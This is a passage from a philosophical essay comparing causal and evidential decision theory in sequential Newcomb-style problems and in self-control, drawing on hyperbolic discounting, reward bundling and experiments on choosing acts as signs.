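Schwarz replies that the better pair of acts is never among the agent's options. Suppose she has settled on one box and is confident that the predictor expected this. At the first stage, she chooses between $125 and the $25 she would get if she took both boxes, because she would still bet on the predictor afterwards. At the second stage, she chooses between $125 and the $75 she would get from the other bet. She takes the better option both times. To get $175, she would have to change both acts, and she does not control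 both at either stage.

At the second stage, she may think that she should have taken both boxes, because she could then bet against the predictor and make $175. Schwarz says this isn't real regret, because if she had taken both boxes, she would still have bet on the predictor and ended up with $25.

Weirich had given a similar answer in 2010. He argued that a sequence of acts is rational if each act in it is rational, because a person directly controls her options at each stage but controls the whole sequence only indirectly.

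This seems to adequately answer the charge that CDT violates its own principle. But if control explains the result, CDT's advice should change when the agent controls both acts at once.

### Making both choices at once

Suppose she has to submit her choice of boxes and her bet together on one form. If she settles on taking one box and betting on the predictor, she will be nearly certain that the predictor expected one-boxing. Taking both boxes and betting against the predictor will then look $50 better, and this time she can choose it. If she settles on that pair instead, she will expect the opaque box to be empty, and taking one box and betting against the predictor will look better. Whichever pair she settles on, another will then look better.

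According to Schwarz, she should therefore remain undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end, she should be evenly torn between the two pairs that include a bet against the predictor. If the predictor can foresee it, she should be evenly torn between the two that include a bet on the predictor. Either way she makes $75 on average, compared with the $125 she could have made by choosing in two steps.

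So CDT's advice would change if the form had two pages and she had to hand in one a second before the other. Schwarz accepts this, since what she controls has changed. The position is consistent, but it makes the advice depend on a very small difference. It is also unclear when a person controls two acts at once, since even on a one-page form she has to make one mark before the other.

EDT gives the same advice in both versions. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, EDT values the four pairs, in the order of the table, at $123, $75, $25 and −$23. Someone who chooses a pair picks the first, because it has the highest value. Someone who works backwards compares the first two values to choose a bet after one-boxing and the last two to choose a bet after two-boxing, then compares the winners and also arrives at the first pair.

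This holds for EDT whenever the person is certain what she will do later and learns nothing in the meantime except what she has done. It can fail if she learns something else. In Wells's coin toss, a follower of EDT would like to plan to take the box for free, but decides to buy it once she has seen the light. Under CDT, by contrast, what she does can differ from what she planned even when she learns only what she has done.

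### The version with a coin

Schwarz adds a third option to the first stage of Newcomb Insurance, which is to let a fair coin decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can't foresee how the coin will land, so if she tosses it, the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. On average over the two ways the coin can land, the new option pays:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
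|---|---|---|
| Tosses, bets the predictor was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Tosses, bets the predictor was wrong | $125 | $25 |

If she could fix both stages in advance, CDT would allow only the plan of tossing the coin and betting against the predictor. Once she has settled on that plan, she thinks both predictions equally likely, so it is worth $75 and no other plan is worth more.

If she chooses in two steps, the answer depends on the version of CDT. In the version Schwarz prefers, she considers only the options that would still look best once she had settled on them, and picks the one with the highest expected payoff at that point. At the first stage, she would expect $125 from one-boxing, $75 from tossing the coin and $25 from two-boxing. She therefore takes one box and bets on the predictor.

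This violates the principle that a person can rationally carry out any plan she could rationally choose. It also means that she should refuse the power to bind herself to a plan in advance. Whatever is in the opaque box, the plan with the coin does at least as well as one-boxing and betting on the predictor. Both pay $125 on average if the box is full, and if it is empty, the coin plan pays $25 instead of −$75. But someone who controls both stages can't rationally settle on one-boxing, so she finds the box full only half the time, while someone who chooses in two steps can settle on it and always finds the box full.

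Schwarz's version of CDT also gives some weight to what a choice indicates. Some first-stage options still look best to the agent once she has settled on them. Among these, one-boxing ranks highest because an agent who settles on it can expect a full box. Schwarz says that when one such option is better than another, it is because it is better news about what the agent has been given to choose from. Someone who accepts his version can therefore object only to using such evidence to justify an option that looks worse than another once the agent has settled on it.

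A more permissive version of CDT allows any option that passes this test and gives evidence no further role. It lets her carry out the plan with the coin. Schwarz shows that, given some assumptions about how she reasons, it allows her to carry out any plan she could rationally choose, except perhaps in odd cases where she can't tell what she would do later. But it also allows her to take both boxes and end up with $25.

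His preferred version can even lead someone to abandon a plan halfway. In Two Buttons, a person can press one button and then another, and an accurate predictor has forecast both choices. If the predictor expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. Otherwise, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing for anything else. The only plan she could settle on in advance is to press both. But once she has pressed the first, she could also settle on stopping there, because no option would then look better, and stopping pays $12 instead of $10.

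### Paying to swap a box

In Newcomb Insurance, a follower of CDT can do as well as anybody. In Utility Cycle, which Gallow presents in *Escaping the Cycle*, she can't. Having taken one of the three boxes, she can pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. The predictor filled the boxes according to a forecast of which one she would end up with, and −$100 stands for a bill:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
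|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Box C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, and each of the other two boxes has a 10 per cent chance of being the predicted one. This single forecast links the two stages because the box she ends up with depends on both of her choices.

Suppose she has taken box A. She will end up with A or B, so there is a 10 per cent chance that the predictor expected C. If the predictor expected A or B, box B is worth $100 more than box A. If the predictor expected C, it is worth $200 less. Swapping therefore gains her an average of 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70, however likely she is to swap, so under CDT she should pay the $60. The same reasoning applies if she took B or C.

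Yet she loses $60 on average, and if she wanted box B, she could have taken it at the start and kept it.

This case resembles Newcomb Insurance. Before she chose, the three forecasts were equally likely and box B was worth no more on average than box A. Taking A made it unlikely that the predictor expected C, which is the only reason the swap looks worth $60. Her payment is also odder than the one in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, where the buyer pays to avoid a bad purchase. She has no mistake to correct, because the three boxes were equally good choices.

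To support his comparison with Newcomb's problem, Schwarz supposes that the predictor correctly foresaw both the first choice and whether the person will swap. If a follower of CDT takes box A, she finds a bill for $100 in it and nothing in box B, so her second choice is between −$100 and −$60. If a follower of EDT takes box A, she finds nothing in it and $100 in box B, so her second choice is between $0 and $40. Schwarz therefore thinks the setup disfavours followers of CDT.

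Gallow, who also defends CDT's advice to swap, rejects this excuse because both kinds of people face the same environment, and anyone who refused to pay would do better in it. Schwarz concedes that followers of CDT don't strictly have worse options at the first stage, when everyone can choose any of the three boxes. This concession seems to me important on his own terms, because in Newcomb's problem a two-boxer could not have done anything to put the million in the empty box.

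Here, she could have taken box B for free. Schwarz can answer that she never controlled both choices together, but that answer relies on the reply from control, and the comparison with Newcomb's problem adds little to it.

The same reply explains why swapping can look good as an act and bad as part of a plan. Every plan that includes a swap is $60 worse than taking the next box and keeping it. But if she considers the swap separately, before she knows which box she will take, she can reason that a perfect predictor foresaw her choice, whichever it is, so the next box will be worth $100 more. Schwarz concludes that she should already favour swapping. She can vary her first choice when she compares plans, but when she considers the swap separately, that choice is a fact about her from which she can draw conclusions.

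The result also depends on whether the predictor can foresee an arbitrary choice. At the first stage she has no reason to prefer any box over the others, so she may have to pick arbitrarily. If the predictor couldn't foresee that pick, the three forecasts would remain equally likely and the swap wouldn't be worth paying for.

In another of Gallow's cases, a follower of CDT pays $60 to have the boxes offered in a different order. If she doesn't pay, she can take A or go on to choose between B and C. She knows she would choose C over B, and she prefers A to C, so she would take A. If she pays, she can take B or go on to choose between A and C. By the same reasoning, she would take B. Since B looks $70 better than A, she pays, although she could have refused A and taken B for free. Gallow points out that a defender of CDT who accepts such losses can't use Wells's argument that EDT leads to predictable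 losses.

### Consistency and the evidential link

The person's first act is not evidence about her second in any of these cases. In Newcomb Insurance, she bets that the predictor was right, whether she took one box or two, and in Gallow's case she swaps whichever box she took. The strength of the link between the two acts, d, is therefore 0. Her first choice is evidence about a forecast, which affects the value of her second choice. A clash between plans and acts in such a case is no reason to think that restraint tonight is evidence of restraint next week, or that such evidence should count.

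Gallow also argues that the clash isn't specific to one theory. A follower of either theory could hold that a rational person forms the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A follower who held this view would keep her first box even under CDT. If she rejects it, she may make a series of choices she would not have planned, whichever theory she follows. Whether to stick to a plan is a question about commitment, which the drinker would face even if d were 0.

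Ahmed's first two premises do bear on the link. Suppose that after tonight's choice someone offers the drinker a bet that pays $1 if she refuses a drink next week, and that $1 is too little to affect what she does. If she would pay up to 82 cents for the bet after refusing tonight but only up to 18 cents after drinking, the difference between her prices gives a d of 0.64. (This difference would include any causal effect of tonight's choice, but the running example assumes there is none.) She can work out both prices before she chooses, so she can't say that the link exists only for other people.

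The prices also distinguish two reasons for setting d at 0. If the tickle defence is right about her, she already knows everything tonight's choice could reveal, and she would pay the same price whatever she chose. If the prices differ, her self-knowledge hasn't removed the evidential link. A causal decision theorist may still advise her to drink, but only by arguing that the link shouldn't count.

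## Restraint now as evidence of restraint later

Even if evidential links count, one link may be too weak to matter. A drinker who remembers 100 similar choices has a d of about 0.01, but under EDT, d must exceed 0.5 before one later act of restraint can justify restraint tonight. Most people who struggle with drink, however, expect to face the choice many more times. The psychiatrist George Ainslie bases his account of willpower on this repetition: a person resists temptation by seeing tonight's choice as a sample of a long series, which puts the whole series at stake.

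### Why the drink looks better up close

Economists have usually assumed that people discount the future exponentially, so that a reward loses the same share of its remaining value with each day of delay. Someone who discounts this way never changes her mind about two rewards just because they have come closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, gives the most common formula:

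present value = value if immediate / (1 + k × delay)

The number k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per day, that a drink is worth 6 to the drinker at the moment she has it, and that refusing gives her a clear head worth 10 the next day. Tonight the drink is worth 6 and the clear head 10/2 = 5, so she prefers to drink. A week ago, with the same information, she preferred to refuse, because the drink was then worth 6/8 = 0.75 and the clear head 10/9 = 1.11.

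People do reverse their preferences like this. *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses* (Ainslie, 2010) describes an experiment in which students preferred a short break from an irritating noise to a longer but later one. When 15 seconds were added to the wait before each break, they preferred the longer break. Similarly, people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years often no longer preferred the $50 when both payments were delayed by another three years. However, Ainslie also cites studies that failed to find hyperbolic discounting or found choices that don't fit it, so the formula is at best a good approximation.

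### Bundling a series of choices

Now suppose that she faces the same choice on four evenings in a row. Valued from tonight, the rewards are as follows:

| Evening | Drinking | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Tomorrow | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| In two days | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| In three days | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| All four | 12.50 | 12.83 |

Drinking has the higher value tonight, but refusing does on each later evening. Over the first three evenings, drinking still has the higher total, 11 to 10.83, but adding the fourth puts refusing ahead. If she had to make a single decision now for all four evenings, she would refuse.

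Exponential discounting can't produce this result. If rewards lost half their value each day, drinking would be worth 6 tonight and refusing 5, and tomorrow's values would be 3 and 2.5. Drinking would be ahead by the same proportion every evening, so adding more evenings to the comparison would never put refusing ahead.

Many economists prefer a simpler rule, which David Laibson introduced to the study of impulsive choice. Any reward that isn't immediate loses a fixed share of its value, and exponential discounting also applies. Suppose every delayed reward counts for half and there is no further discounting. Tonight, drinking is again worth 6 and refusing 5. On any later evening, drinking is worth 3 and refusing 5. Restraint therefore loses her 1 tonight and gains her 2 on each later evening, which are the payoffs of the running example.

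Under this rule, adding just one later evening makes refusing the better series. Ainslie objects that this works only for someone who is already patient about distant rewards, and he thinks people have to learn that patience. His objection concerns where patience comes from, and it gives no reason to doubt that bundling would help patient people who follow Laibson's rule.

### The present choice as a test case

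Nobody can make the choices for all four evenings tonight. Even if the drinker could, she would do better still by drinking tonight and refusing on the other three, which is worth 13.83. Gold describes a smoker in the same position. He would most like to smoke today and quit tomorrow, but tomorrow he will again want to wait one more day.

According to Ainslie, a prediction about herself can hold her back. If she drinks tonight because the drink is close, she has reason to expect that she will do the same tomorrow. He compares her successive selves to players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Her later selves can't punish her for drinking, but they may see less point in refusing once they no longer expect the others to refuse.

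How much evidence tonight's choice gives about later ones depends on which series of choices it belongs to. An alcoholic may tell herself that New Year's Eve doesn't count, and then that birthdays and Saturdays don't either. Ainslie thinks a rule is easier to keep if it draws a bright line, as total abstinence does. He points out that most smokers and about half of alcoholics quit for good, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The comparison is loose, since eating differs from smoking in many ways besides the lack of a bright line.

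An excuse weakens the evidential link if it identifies something about tonight that other evenings lack. A drink at her daughter's wedding is poor evidence about whether she will drink on an ordinary Tuesday. But if she finds a new excuse every week, tonight's choice is also evidence of her readiness to find excuses.

Ainslie uses a thought experiment, developed with John Monterosso, to show that people treat choices as test cases. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, the cigarette seems harmless. Ainslie concludes that refusing is worth the effort only while her later conduct is in doubt, and that the present choice must therefore matter as a precedent.

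The conclusion doesn't show whether tonight's choice matters to her as evidence of her later choices or as an influence on them. By fixing what she will do later, the angel removes both the evidential link and any effect tonight's cigarette would have through habit or lost confidence. A smoker who cared only about causal effects would react in the same way. A better test would be for the angel to promise that tonight's choice would leave no trace in her memory or body, but leave her later choices open. If she still thought refusing worthwhile, her reason would have to be what the choice indicates about those later choices.

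### Adding up many weak links

In Ainslie's bundle, she either refuses every time or drinks every time, which amounts to a d of 1. A real person's known record usually makes the link much weaker, but weak links to many later choices can add up.

With n known past choices, and on the assumption that their order carries no information, restraint tonight raises the probability of restraint on any later occasion by 1/(n + 3). Expected numbers simply add, so over N later choices the expected number of restraints rises by

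N/(n + 3)

Each is worth 2, and restraint tonight loses 1. EDT therefore favours restraint when 2N/(n + 3) exceeds 1, that is, when N exceeds (n + 3)/2.

| Known past choices (n) | Shift per later choice | Later choices needed (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 502 |

At n = 100, 51 later choices are worth 102/103, just short of the cost, and 52 are worth 104/103, just over it. Roughly, EDT favours restraint for anyone who expects to face the choice in future at least half as many times as she has already faced it. With a record this long, the starting assumption about people's rates hardly matters. If the link with no record were 0.3 instead of a third, she would still need 52 later choices.

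However, the result depends heavily on how she values the future. The calculation treats a refusal in ten years as worth as much to her tonight as a refusal next week. If each later refusal were worth 1 per cent less than the one before, she would need 74 later choices. At 2 per cent, no number would be enough, because the discounted refusals would always total less than 51.5 full ones.

Hyperbolic discounting at the rate in the table of four evenings weakens the case for restraint even further. The three later evenings are worth 1.33 in total, so EDT favours refusing only if d is above 0.75. With a year of evenings ahead, d would have to be about 0.06, six times the 1/103 she has after 100 choices. At 1/103, she would need some 800 billion evenings ahead for EDT to favour refusing. Steep hyperbolic discounting explains why she is tempted, but it also leaves her little to gain from weak evidence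 about the distant future.

EDT needs far fewer later weeks to favour restraint if her conduct comes in phases, as with the former heavy drinker who switches between restrained and indulgent phases. When her choices matched her phase 95 per cent of the time, d for next week was about 0.41, which is too low on its own for EDT to favour restraint. The value for the week after is nine tenths of that, or 0.37. The two add up to 0.78, which is enough. This seems closer to what recovering alcoholics fear about one drink than a slow build-up of hundredths over many weeks.

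If the tickle defence is right about the drinker, though, all of these sums add up zeros.

### Whether later restraint is a reason to refuse now

Ahmed uses EDT to justify this kind of self-control in *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018). The drinker prefers a series of refusals to a series of drinks, but can choose only tonight's act. Under EDT, she compares the series she should expect if she refuses with the one she should expect if she drinks. Refusing can then be the better choice, even though the drink is better tonight and refusing will not cause any later refusal. Under CDT, the rest of the series has the same value whether she refuses or drinks tonight, so she drinks.

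Self-control makes EDT look more plausible than most examples do. Many people find it absurd to avoid chocolate because eating it is a sign of a migraine, but hardly anyone finds it absurd to refuse a drink by thinking "if I give in now, I'll always give in".

The philosopher Michael Bratman had already objected to this reasoning in *Planning and Temptation* (1995), which discusses Ainslie's earlier work. Bratman imagines a pianist who performs every night and has dinner beforehand with a friend who offers him good wine. Wine spoils his playing, and in a calm moment he would rather play well, but at dinner he prefers the wine. Ainslie would have him see tonight's choice as one between a series of good performances and a series of bad ones. Bratman asks why he should. The pianist has an ordinary reason to abstain tonight if doing so would help cause him to abstain on later nights. But if abstaining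 would only be a sign that he will abstain later, that gives him no reason to do it, because he would be abstaining to get good news about something he isn't affecting.

As an objection to EDT, Bratman's point repeats the case for two-boxing, which Ahmed rejects. It has more force against Ainslie, who presents bundling as something a person can do for reasons she herself accepts. A person who accepts Bratman's point can't make herself refuse by reflecting on what refusing would indicate, any more than a convinced two-boxer can talk herself into leaving the $1,000.

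Another difficulty arises within EDT. Suppose the drinker has a record of 100 choices and 52 to come after tonight. Under EDT, she should refuse. Next time she will have a record of 101 and 51 to come, and 2 × 51/104 is less than 1, so under EDT she should drink. If she knows that she follows EDT, she can foresee this, and refusing tonight is no longer a sign that she will refuse next time. The formula assumed that her choices were like draws from one unchanging source, which isn't true of an agent who recalculates each time. A long or indefinite future only postpones the problem. If she always expects 200 more choices, under EDT she should refuse until her record approaches 400.

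The sum is therefore most reliable for people who don't calculate it or can't predict how they will reason next time, a group that may well include most drinkers.

Bratman's own account of willpower relies on plans. Someone who has sensibly decided not to drink can have good reason not to reconsider when a drink arrives. In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Bermúdez describes a similar figure in decision theory, the resolute chooser, who sticks to her earlier plan even though she now prefers to abandon it. Only her present preferences count in standard decision theory, so she doesn't maximise expected value as she now sees it. Ainslie replies to Bratman that people sometimes do reconsider a plan while fully aware of the temptation, and still keep it.

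Gold suggests that a person can ask "What should I, the person over time, do?" instead of "What should I do now?", then work out the best combination of acts for all her successive selves and perform tonight's part of it. If a clear head is worth 10 over her life and a drink 6, the best combination is to refuse every time. This gives her a reason to refuse even if d is 0. It doesn't settle what she should do if she expects her later selves to ask "What should I do now?" and drink.

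### Self-trust and self-signalling

Ainslie's own explanation of why a recovering alcoholic avoids a single drink is largely causal: a lapse would damage the self-trust that gives her a reason to hold out. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed this idea in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). In their economic model, as Ainslie explains, people remember their past motives and feelings imperfectly and so have to judge themselves by what they did. The effect of tonight's choice runs through memory:

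1. She refuses tonight, and later remembers that she refused but not how strong the craving was.
2. She infers that she can probably resist.
3. Because she expects to resist, she thinks it worth trying.

A causal decision theorist can count all of this, and she can also add it up over many choices. If remembering tonight's refusal raised the probability of restraint by 0.02 on each later occasion, 26 later occasions would be enough for CDT to favour refusing, since 2 × 0.02 × 26 = 1.04.

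This reason also applies if she knows herself well. Tonight she can feel exactly how much she wants the drink, so she may learn nothing new from refusing. In a month she will have forgotten the feeling, and she can then learn something from having refused. But remembering a long record limits the effect, as it limits d, because one more refusal will hardly encourage someone who remembers a hundred. The effect should be larger for people with short or mixed records, and for those whose rule of total abstinence makes a single lapse hard to overlook.

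Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed a model of self-signalling in which a person cares directly about what her act reveals about her. She is unsure whether she has some trait, such as a strong will, and would enjoy discovering that she does. An act's value to her is its ordinary value plus what they call diagnostic utility, the value of the news it gives her about herself.

Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the restrained type, who refuses on 90 per cent of evenings, or the indulgent type, who refuses on 10 per cent. Her probability of being the restrained type would rise to 0.9 if she refused and fall to 0.1 if she drank. If being certain that she is the restrained type is worth W more to her than being certain that she isn't, refusing has 0.8W more diagnostic utility than drinking. She refuses if W is above 1.25.

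This calculation doesn't involve later restraint, so she would refuse even the last drink she would ever be offered. In the running example, EDT gives her no reason to refuse if there is no later choice. And if diagnostic utility is the pleasure she gets from believing well of herself, her refusal causes that pleasure, so CDT can count it too. Refusing a drink because of "what it would say about me" is therefore not enough to show that someone follows EDT.

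### Experiments in which one choice fixes the rest

Experimenters have tested bundling either by having one decision determine a whole series of rewards, or by leaving the later choices free and suggesting that the present choice predicts them.

In a study published in 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello used an auction to find, for each student, the smallest early sum of money that the student preferred to a larger later one. They then offered five such choices, several days apart. Some students chose separately each time, while others chose once, at the start, for all five occasions. A much larger proportion took the larger, later rewards when they chose for all five at once. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

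A possible flaw in such designs is that a bundle offers more money than a single reward, and people are more patient about larger sums. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed it by holding the totals fixed. They asked 252 adults online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. They looked for the delay at which each person found the two options equally good, and this delay also separated one instalment from the next:

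| Instalments | Typical delay people would accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days |
| 9 | 715 days |

Adding up hyperbolic values predicted these figures fairly well on average, but individual responses varied too much to show that the predictions were exact. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* found that bundling also made cigarette smokers give more weight to delayed losses of money, and that the effect was larger than for gains. This is encouraging for self-control because hangovers and illness are delayed losses.

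However, none of these results supports the evidential reading, because none shows that anyone treats one free choice as evidence about another. People were more patient when they chose for a series, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. When one decision settles five rewards, it causes all five, and CDT recommends weighing them all. Ainslie and Monterosso even found the effect in rats, which presumably weren't predicting their own conduct. The rats chose the larger, later amount of sugar water more often when one choice covered three trials.

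### Experiments in which later choices stay free

Kirby and Guastello's third group is more directly relevant. Its students chose freely each time, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". They took the larger, later reward more often than students who heard no such suggestion, but less often than students who had to choose for the whole series. The suggestion's effect was weaker for money than for food. According to Stein and Madden, it was statistically significant for pizza but not for money.

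Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, used a similar design with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. Each student made four choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller sum in one day and a larger sum in ten days, and received the money chosen. One group heard nothing about a series, one heard the same suggestion as Kirby and Guastello's students, and one made a first choice that also determined the other three. Smokers chose the larger, later sum more often if they heard the suggestion or had to choose for the series, but non-smokers did not. Hofmeyr and colleagues had expected non-smokers to benefit less, on the theory that non-smokers already tend to see their choices as a series.

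*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (Scholten, Scheres and colleagues, 2019) reviewed four bundling experiments, three of which had positive results. That count includes experiments in which one choice fixed the others, so there is less evidence on suggestion alone, and it is more mixed. Suggestion worked for choices about pizza and for smokers' choices about money, but not clearly for students' choices about money in the earlier study or for non-smokers.

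We would expect the positive results if people follow EDT. The suggestion gives them no new power over their later choices, but if it works by raising their d, EDT explains why they become more patient. However, the students may have taken the suggestion as a hint about which choice the experimenters approved of, or they may have thought that a patient first choice would make it easier to be patient later, which is a causal reason.

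In the Cape Town experiment, the smokers' preference for the larger sum grew as they gained experience with the choices, which fits the evidential reading badly. The experimenters had told students to expect four to six choices, so fewer remained after each one, and the evidential reason to be patient should have weakened. Growing self-trust or habit explains the trend better, but with only 30 smokers divided among three groups, the trend is weak evidence.

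Thinking about a series of choices can also backfire. Someone choosing breakfast may take the cake today because she expects to choose the fruit tomorrow. She doesn't see today's choice as a sign of her later ones. Reminding her that she will choose again will therefore encourage restraint only if she believes that she will probably choose the same way as she does today.

### Choosing an act for what it indicates

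The clearest evidence that people sometimes choose an act as a sign comes from an experiment that involved no later choice. In *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984), George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked 38 students to keep an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear. The students then pedalled an exercise bicycle for a minute and put an arm in the water again. Before this second trial, they heard that there are supposedly two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer life. Half heard that people with the healthier type can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half heard that such people can bear it for less time.

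Students in the first group tended to keep their arm in the water longer than before, and students in the second group tended to take it out sooner. Holding out for longer can't change what type of heart a person has, so CDT gives no reason to do so. The students behaved as if they wanted the good sign. (Some may simply have assumed that they were healthy and expected the water to feel different, which could have changed how it felt.)

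When asked afterwards, only 9 of the 38 admitted that they had tried to change how long they lasted. Just 2 of those 9 concluded that they had the healthier heart, compared with 20 of the 29 who denied trying. Those who knew why they had held out mostly saw that holding out was no longer good evidence about their hearts. The result fits Bodner and Prelec's model, in which people want the news itself, better than it fits EDT, because a careful follower of EDT would have allowed for her own motive before she put her arm in the water.

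A drinker's motive needn't weaken the evidence in the same way, because it can also influence her later choices, whereas wanting a healthy heart has no such connection with having one. If she refuses tonight only because refusing would be a good sign, and the same thought will occur to her next week, her refusal is still evidence that she will refuse then.
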